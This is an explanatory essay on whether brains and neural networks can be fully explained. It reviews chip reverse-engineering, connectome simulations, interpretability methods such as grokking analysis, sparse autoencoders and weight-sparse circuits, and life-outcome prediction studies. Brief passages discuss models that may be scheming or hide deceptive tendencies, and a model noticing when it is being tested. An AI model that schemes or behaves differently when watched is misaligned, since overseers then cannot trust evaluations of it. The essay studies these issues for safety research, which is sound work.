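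The 6502 has a short explanation, but the methods did not reveal it even with perfect data. Poor results from similar methods are therefore weak evidence that a neural network has no short explanation. This weakens the part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case that rests on a decade of disappointing research. The experiment also casts doubt on some apparent successes, because several of the misleading results looked like discoveries.

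### Is a chip enough like a brain?

Some neuroscientists thought the comparison was unfair. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls it "provocative, but misleading". Brains have many spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and their connections change whenever they learn. In a brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run many different programs.

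This last objection is a good one, because the instructions for Donkey Kong are stored outside the processor, so dissecting it could not reveal the game. However, Jonas and Kording were looking for the processor's own organisation, and the methods failed to reveal that too. A neural network resembles a brain in that it stores what it has learned in the same connections that do the computing, and nobody designed its internal parts. But experimenters can inspect all of it and repeat a run exactly, as they can with the processor.

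In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster makes a different objection, that Jonas and Kording left out a powerful method. An experimenter could vary the voltages on one transistor to learn how it works, then on a handful to discover logic gates, then move on to adders and larger modules. Combined with the wiring diagram, this might lead to the engineers' account of the chip. Benster doubts that it would be as easy in a brain, because nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a similar hierarchy. Damage also affects a brain differently. When researchers destroyed small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae, the fish usually changed their swimming in subtle ways, and after damage to one area thought to be important for swimming, they swam more often.

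Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic to the experiment, and told Science News that neuroscientists can attribute functions to areas of the brain without understanding how the brain computes. Jonas and Kording warned against generalising from processors to brains and described their use of the methods as naive. They recommended the chip as a testing ground for better methods. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) uses it this way. A network learns from one part of the chip to infer which transistors influence which, and is then tested on another part, where the right answers are already known from experiments.

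### What wiring diagrams leave out

The 1986 diagram of the worm was the first complete map of the connections in any animal's nervous system, according to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015). *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (Emmons, 2024) states that the functions of many of the worm's neurons were still unknown almost four decades later.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the diagram predicts the way signals travel. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time, and recorded how the others responded. With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then compared the responses with those of a simulation based on the diagram, using the score

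R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average response every time scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, although pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. Adjusting the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements improved the score, but agreement was still poor.

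One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through a connection on the diagram. Worms with a mutation that disrupts this kind of signalling matched the diagram somewhat better. Researchers can also get better results by fitting a model to recordings of activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes one such model, which has a bias towards moving forwards, as real worms do.

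The fruit fly's diagram has turned out to be more useful. FlyWire, a project to map the brain of a female fly, published a diagram of 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections in October 2024. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced a male equivalent in September 2026 (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). It has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

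Shiu, Sterne and colleagues had already turned a fly's wiring diagram into a simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, whose effect fades over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers used the simulation to predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

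Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, October 2026) gave such a simulation a body. They connected 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord to simulated legs, without training the network. Under two fixed rules, smells and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of motor neurons moved the legs. The simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour.

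| Version of the simulated fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron keeps its number of connections but gets new partners | 18% |
| Mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, disabled | 11% |
| Original leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The pattern of connections therefore carries a lot of information about how a fly finds food. But when Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles, only seven behaved as they do in the animal. The signal for an emergency take-off, for example, did not reach its muscle neuron, because it normally crosses an electrical connection that the diagram does not include. An odour also activated 68 per cent of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The team had to weaken one class of connections to 15 per cent of its original strength to get close to the real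 figure.

Researchers can damage or rewire a simulated nervous system as often as they like, which is how they found that this behaviour depends on the mushroom body. But a working simulation is not in itself an explanation, just as a second copy of a language model would not explain the first.

### Marr's three levels

A wiring diagram describes a system's hardware. The vision scientist David Marr argued in 1982 that to understand a system, people also need to know what it computes and by what steps. A fly's sense of direction is one of the few cases in which neuroscientists can say something about all three.

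| Level | The chip's adder | A fly's sense of direction | A large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes | The sum of two numbers | Which way the fly is facing | A probability for each possible next word |
| By what steps | Column by column, with carries | A patch of activity moves around a ring as the fly turns | Mostly unknown |
| In what hardware | Transistors that form logic gates | Identified types of neuron in the central brain | Weights and activations, all of them readable |

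Zador lists several other successes in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, published in April 2026. At the level of hardware, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a neuron produces an electrical pulse. Their main equation is

C · dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

where V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current entering from outside. The next two terms describe sodium and potassium, and the last describes a small leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n, which have their own equations, give the state of the sodium and potassium channels. Sodium rushes in and raises the voltage, then potassium flows out and lowers it again. The equations predict the shape of the pulse, and a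 student can see why it has that shape.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. This led to the idea that the brain works in steps, detecting simple features and then combining them into complex ones, which later inspired the networks that recognise objects in photographs. Experiments on behaviour led to another theory, that a decision is the gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. This theory gave neuroscientists a pattern to look for in the brain, and they later found neurons whose activity rises in the way it describes.

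Most of these successes concern single cells or narrow tasks. There is no comparable account of how a person understands a sentence. The second premise of the argument for doing without explanations, that people are opaque to one another, is therefore well supported as a claim about brains, but this doesn't show how well people can predict one another's conduct.

### Better predictions from less intelligible models

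The most accurate models of the visual cortex are now neural networks themselves. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that were watching videos. They trained the shared part of a network on more than 900 minutes of data from eight of the mice, and then adapted it to new ones. They scored it by

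normalised correlation = (correlation between predicted and recorded responses) / (highest correlation that a perfect model could reach)

The division matters because a neuron's response varies even when the same video is repeated. The adapted network needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse to pass a median score of 0.65, while networks trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour. At that score, the network captured roughly 42 per cent (0.65 squared) of the variation that any model could predict in a typical neuron. It also predicted responses to moving dots and striped patterns, although it was trained only on natural videos.

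A model can predict well without describing the mechanism in detail. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. Its model treats the neurons as independent of one another once the behaviour is known, which makes the model practical but ignores how the neurons are connected.

The philosopher Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that accuracy in such models has come at the cost of understanding. Chirimuuta borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, by which a theory is intelligible if scientists can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. Older models of visual neurons often pass. In a simple one,

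response = (light in the excitatory region) − (light in the inhibitory region)

anyone can see that more light in the excitatory region produces a stronger response. These models worked fairly well with the artificial stimuli of the laboratory, so for a time the same model could provide both prediction and understanding. They do worse under natural conditions, where neurons respond in more complicated ways. A trained network copes better, but what it has learned about the neuron is buried in its weights. Neuroscientists then have two systems that they cannot explain.

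Chirimuuta limits this claim to models meant to capture what neurons compute, and finds the trade-off in two cases, the motor cortex and the visual system. How intelligible a model is also depends on scientists' skills and background knowledge, so the trade-off could shrink if researchers learned to explain networks.

An accurate model can also help people find simple rules. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, from February 2026, feeds thousands of image fragments to a predictive model of mouse neurons. It describes neurons whose field of view has two parts, one that responds to a fixed pattern and one that accepts many variations. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports another simple rule, that neurons with similar responses to videos tend to be connected, even across visual areas. The data come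 from *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, a project that recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse and then reconstructed half a billion connections in the same tissue.

Zador argues that such rules are worth having even when predictions are already good. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces between the planets, the law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsense and changed with the data they examined. A network like this may work well on familiar cases but fail on a new kind of problem, such as sending a rocket to the moon. Behavioural tests that resemble the training data would not reveal this weakness.

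### How much does full access help?

Interpretability researchers have much better access to their subject than neuroscientists do. Randi and colleagues could activate one neuron every 30 seconds, for at most 40 minutes per worm, and another neuron's response sometimes changed in size or even direction between trials. Mapping the connections in the mouse's cortex destroyed the tissue, so the researchers could not test a new idea on the same animal afterwards.

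In a neural network, a researcher can record every activation, change one of them and run the same input again with everything else as it was. The effect of the change is

effect = (output with the activation changed) − (original output)

If the software performs its arithmetic in the same way both times, one pair of runs gives the exact answer for that input. A brain's response varies from trial to trial. If the variation has standard deviation σ, the average of n independent trials has a typical error of σ/√n, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many trials. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and other interpretability researchers regard this access as a major advantage over neuroscience.

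Sceptics can reply that Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip. Chirimuuta quotes the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who pointed out in 2015 that researchers know every connection in an artificial network and its entire training history, "yet a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us". They added that nobody had a suitable benchmark for such understanding. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that interpretability researchers are repeating the mistakes of the chip experiment by mapping correlations in systems whose organisation they do not know. One of Seol's examples is activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run into another and see how the output changes. This method is causal rather than correlational, but so was disabling transistors, and the results of that experiment misleadingly suggested that the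 chip had parts for Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording used only some of the access they had to the chip. They changed one transistor at a time while it started up a complicated game, and never gave it a simple task. A researcher studying a language model can compare two prompts that differ by a single word, change several activations together, and check a proposed explanation on thousands of new inputs. Researchers can also train a different network that is easier to take apart, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes circuits, found in sparse models, that are often simple enough to understand fully in a day's work. Neurons chosen at random from elsewhere in the same models are generally much harder to interpret.

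## Experiments that take neural networks apart

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation with small networks that do a single task. The best-known example is a network that learned to add. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains almost everything this network does. No one has explained a language model of any useful size this fully.

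### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, 512 neurons and a little over 200,000 weights to do *modular addition*, which works like a clock with 113 hours. After 112 the count returns to 0, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to get almost all the others right.

It does this by turning numbers into angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, each step of 1 is k/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and dropping any full turns has the same effect as subtracting 113. With k = 14, the sum looks like this:

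| Number | Turns (14 × number / 113) | After dropping full turns |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 980/113 | 76/113 |
| 60 | 840/113 | 49/113 |
| 70 + 60 | 1,820/113 | 12/113 |
| 17 | 238/113 | 12/113 |

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives every possible answer c a score:

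score(c) = Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the two numbers and α_k is the strength of frequency k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would leave the network prone to mistakes, because with k = 14 the wrong answer 25 gets a cosine of 0.998. This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal strength, 17 would score 5 and 25 would score about 1.4.

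Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by substituting it for parts of the network. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's values reduced the error. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency, and replacing their activations with simple formulas did not affect accuracy. Erasing any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while erasing everything else made it perform better.

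Early in training, the network memorised its examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been developing for thousands of passes before this rise, even though the network's answers showed no progress during that time.

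Modular addition is a very favourable case because a short program can do it without a table of facts. Even so, the explanation does not cover every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings led to different circuits.

Networks that learned modular multiplication were harder to explain because they seemed to use all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition. Every non-zero number on the clock is a power of one particular number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. Seen this way, the network has a simple structure and uses the exponents to turn multiplication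 into addition. The usual method had missed this short explanation, as had also happened with the computer chip.

### More features than neurons

Language models are harder to take apart because of superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons. Suppose that a network has only two neurons but needs to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane formed by the two activations, with 120 degrees between them:

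A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature means multiplying its direction by the activations, number by number, adding the products and replacing any negative result with 0. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Two neurons can therefore represent three features without confusion, as long as the features appear one at a time. If A and B appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are each 0.5 instead of 1.

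Such errors are rare if the features are rare. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network can gain a lot from superposition. But superposition makes the network harder for researchers to interpret. In the example, the first neuron's activation changes with all three features.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. From a list of activations x, it computes

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)  and  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

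where f contains the strength of each feature and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature in the dictionary. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. Other versions keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

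Nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model to compare with the dictionary. Instead, researchers can put x̂ back into the model in place of x and see how much worse it predicts text. To make the loss of accuracy easier to interpret, they can convert it into *pretraining compute recovered*:

(computation the original model had used when it first predicted as well as the rebuilt one) / (all the computation used to train the original)

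In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI rebuilt the activations of one layer of GPT-4 from a dictionary of 16 million features. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 with this rebuilt layer predicted text about as well as it had after a tenth of its pretraining compute had been used.

The loss is smaller than the figure suggests, because models learn fastest at the start of training. After a tenth of its training, a model can already write grammatical text and recall many common facts. But developers pay for the rest because it adds abilities they want, and the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably learned late. The experiment also replaced only one of GPT-4's many layers.

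A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, and it means that larger dictionaries do not always give a truer account of the model. In the extreme case, a dictionary could contain a separate feature for every passage in the training data, and it would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them. Even a good dictionary describes only what the model represents at some point in its computation, not how the weights produce the next set of activations.

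### Cutting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, decompose a network's weights. They tested their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, on a language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

A model stores its weights in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. The method rewrites each matrix W as a sum of very simple ones:

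W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly the incoming activations point along its direction v and adds that amount of its direction u to the output. For example, if v = (1, 1) and u = (0, 2), the activations (3, 1) give a measurement of 4, so the piece adds 4 × (0, 2) = (0, 8).

There are infinitely many ways to divide a matrix like this. The method looks for a useful one as follows.

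1. It creates more pieces than it expects to need. They have to add up to the original weights, apart from a remainder that training keeps small.
2. A second network examines the model's activations and gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1 at each position in the text.
3. The method weakens the unimportant pieces and compares the model's predictions with the original ones. A piece with importance 0 may end up at any strength from 0 to 1, while a piece with importance 1 stays at full strength.
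4. It picks some combinations of strengths at random. It finds others by *adversarial ablation*, a search that repeatedly adjusts the strengths in whatever direction makes the predictions worse.
5. Training changes the pieces and their importances to reduce the damage, with a penalty for calling many pieces important.

The search in step 4 is meant to rule out fake explanations. Suppose someone invents a separate piece for every text in the training data, and calls only that piece important when the model reads that text. With all the other pieces switched off, the predictions would be perfect, even though the pieces would not reflect how the model works. Switching a few of the other pieces back on would ruin the predictions, so this decomposition would fail the test.

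Bushnaq and colleagues divided 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 of them matter at any one position in a text. When the team allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. This is encouraging because it suggests the number in use depends on the model and not on the number allowed. By contrast, dictionaries of features for the same model grew almost in proportion to the size allowed.

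How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which of them are active. The perplexities here follow from the published errors.

| Active pieces | Perplexity | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0 | 100% |
| All pieces | 15.2 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 18.9 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 20.5 | 8% |

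With every piece active, the model is nearly the same as before, only written differently, so the 82 per cent does not measure how much has been explained. The simplification comes from ignoring all but about 205 pieces at each position, and the account then recovers between 8 and 27 per cent. This is similar to the result for GPT-4, though that result covered a single layer and this one covers nearly all of a model that is tiny by comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that the measure can be compared between models only if the models' developers used computation about equally efficiently.

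The account breaks down under a determined search for counterexamples. Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial ablation to change only pieces that the method had labelled unimportant, and measured how far the predictions moved from the original, with 0 meaning no change. The score was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score less than 11.

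Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete resistance to such attacks, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that would almost never line up in practice. These effects are much like the noise that made compact proofs so difficult. They say they do not yet know how much resistance is enough, but think they can achieve substantially more.

In one of their examples, the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The team looked for the smallest set of pieces that would still predict "her" with all the others switched off, and found six. These form two paths that are easy to understand. One carries the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

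The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out much of what the model does to produce it, including how it handles competing answers. When Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary vary the strengths of the other pieces, the probability of the answer fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 pieces, and even then the probability dropped to 0.443 under attack. The team did not try to understand all 150. They believe the same problem affects a large part of the earlier research on circuits.

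They also tried to use what they had learned to change the model's behaviour. One piece of the model responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its output by hand so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The team acknowledges that they chose a task that looked easy for their method.

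### Networks trained to be easy to take apart

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to keep a model's connections from becoming tangled during training, instead of untangling them afterwards. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in an ordinary model has thousands of connections. The researchers aimed to leave each neuron with a few dozen.

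Gao and colleagues studied models trained to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task while every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. If the copied signal is positive, the model predicts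 a double mark. The circuit does the task almost perfectly on its own, and removing it from the full model badly damages performance.

The circuit for nested lists gave Gao and colleagues a prediction to test. A list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets, so the model needs to know how deep it is. It estimates this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far:

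estimated depth ≈ (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one bracket gives 0.1. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A tester without access to the weights could have found the fault by trying long lists, but would have had no particular reason to do so.

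Other circuits are messier. The main parts of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but this task uses only 9 of them, and some of these parts respond to other things in ordinary code. In harder tasks, a single concept may still be spread over several parts. Gao and colleagues also accept that freezing the rest of the model at its average is an imperfect check, and the princess example suggests why. J. Drori published a critique online in 2026, "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

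Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed size, having fewer non-zero weights makes a model easier to understand but less capable. Adding neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both understandability and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models easy to understand. They do not expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

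Sparse models might still help to explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

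Each of these circuits explains one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a person could understand a single weight across all the text a model deals with. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. Another language model read those passages and wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and calculated

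recovery = 1 − (error with the weight restored there − original error) / (error without the weight − original error)

A recovery of 1 means the rule covers all the places where the weight makes a difference. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 0.25. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise the rule "always" would pass. The percentages below refer to non-zero weights.

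| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text | 5% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the better sparse model, at least 85 per cent of the remaining weights have no reliable rule. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects have one. The true share of weights with reliable rules could be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning. But a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it does. The results varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the four models studied stayed in the same order.

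### The largest models

Sparse autoencoders are much less thorough than these methods, but they work on far larger models. By mid-2024, researchers had used them on models with billions of weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Goodfire later trained them on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*). The largest model publicly known to have been analysed this way seems to be Kimi K2 Thinking, with a trillion weights. In *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, Goodfire describes recording 3 billion of the model's activations in one night. Larger models exist, such as Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

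Kimi K2 Thinking is about 15,000 times the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues divided into pieces, but Goodfire did a different kind of analysis on it. They used the recorded activations to explore the model's concepts and to steer it while it was reasoning. Both can be done without explaining how the model arrives at its answers.

A partial view like this is much better evidence that something is present than that it is absent. When researchers find a feature, they can test it by turning it up or down, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. But suppose they look for a feature that represents deception and don't find one. If the dictionary held about 3 per cent of the model's concepts, as Amodei's guess implies for Claude 3 Sonnet, and every concept were equally likely to be included, the search would miss any particular concept about 97 times out of 100. In reality, the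 chance of a miss would be lower for common concepts and higher for rare ones.

The same caution applies to circuits. The six pieces in the princess example show one route by which the model can reach "her", but the model may have other routes, and it may not use this one in a different sentence. A safety case that relies on a model *not* having some hidden tendency therefore needs either a much more complete explanation or separate evidence.

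### Complete explanations or useful ones

Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that has given up trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote that the progress of such work, including their own, had disappointed them. Dictionaries of features still rebuilt activations with significant errors, which showed no sign of disappearing. When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part normally does. Most methods also struggle when a model reasons at length and uses tools, which is the behaviour that matters most today. The team saw no sign that models built to be interpretable would become cheap enough to compete.

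The researchers were also unhappy with how they had measured success. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few features. Nobody knew what a given error meant in practice, so they learned little from a better score. They learned more from trying to use the features. For example, they expected detectors built from features to handle unfamiliar data better, but the detectors mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were good at uncovering things nobody was looking for, such as signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person. When researchers already knew what they wanted, simpler tools usually worked better. The best method for making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to notice that it was in a test came from comparing a single pair of prompts.

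The team now recommends choosing a concrete task, starting with the simplest method, and judging all interpretability research, including the ambitious kind, by its results on such tasks. That seems a fair way to compare tools, but it is less fair to research that mainly aims to give people a reason to trust a model in untested situations, because a set of tasks cannot easily measure this.

Leo Gao defended the older goal of fully explaining a network in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Programmers looking for a fault can print a few values and guess at the cause, or they can use a debugger to examine everything, and often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a full explanation would have the same advantage when two theories about a model predict the same behaviour, as with a model that may be scheming. Future models will also be very different from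 today's, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

Gao does not claim that success is close. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of. Gao sees this as a reason to continue, because there is much progress left to make and researchers can measure it with weaker tests. In 2022 the best explanation of one simple language task involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although a model trained to be explained is easier to explain. Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Kimi K3 is about 24,000 times larger than GPT-1, which had 117 million weights. Gao hopes that patterns found in the small model would make the next one easier to explain.

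A commenter on Gao's essay thought that full human understanding was impossible because no person could hold that much detail. Gao could reply that a person only needs to answer one question at a time, as with an encyclopedia. But the commenter argued that to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it. If Gao's goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, it is hard to see how it differs from Google DeepMind's. This is a strong objection to the goal of full understanding, which Gao admits "might not even be possible", but a weaker one to the research, since the commenter wanted most of it to continue.

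Another commenter wanted to keep both kinds of research because of Amodei's warning that developers could train a model merely to look healthy. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of its symptoms.

Nanda, Smith and colleagues call ambitious work one bet among several, and do not say it should stop. They want their own research to be useful within about ten years, and give particular weight to the possibility that human-level AI will arrive in two to five. The second commenter would call a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much time is left and how much of the work machines can do. Machines already do some of it, since a language model wrote all the rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested. But faster analysis would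 not by itself make the explanations shorter, and so far the most complete ones cover networks that do very little.

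## Studies that predict people without looking at their brains

Altman's comparison assumes that people predict one another well without knowing anything about neurons. Social scientists and psychologists have tested how well they can predict what people will do next from records of what those people have said and done. The predictions are good for some kinds of behaviour and poor for others.

### How children's lives turn out

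The Fragile Families study follows thousands of American families who had a child in a large city around 2000. Researchers interviewed parents, teachers and the children, visited their homes, and tested the children's vocabulary and reading. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe a contest they ran before the data from age 15 became public.

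Teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many of them used machine learning.

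The organisers scored entries by R², the measure used in the worm study. An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is still √(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.89 times as large as the error from guessing the average for every child. At 0.05, it is 0.97 times as large.

Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a simple model that used four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse. The teams' methods varied, but even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes. All the teams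 tended to fail on the same families, such as those who had been evicted or whose children had unusually high or low grades.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

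Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among children with identical data. No method can remove it, because any method must give these children the same forecast. Learning error is the squared gap between that forecast and the children's true average, and better methods or more data can reduce it.

The interviews produced many examples of the first kind. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy called Charles in the study, but he reported 1.75. That term he attended an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. A girl called Bella started to struggle after her father died. Both events happened after the children were nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded them. Lundberg and colleagues also did not find a short list of missing questions that would have made the forecasts much better.

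Charles's mother had not foreseen his bad term either, but she noticed it and stopped him working in the basement, and his grades recovered. A lot of trust between people depends less on long-range forecasts than on someone noticing a problem in time to correct it. The contest therefore doesn't show that people are unpredictable from one day to the next, and its organisers limit their conclusions to these six outcomes and this dataset.

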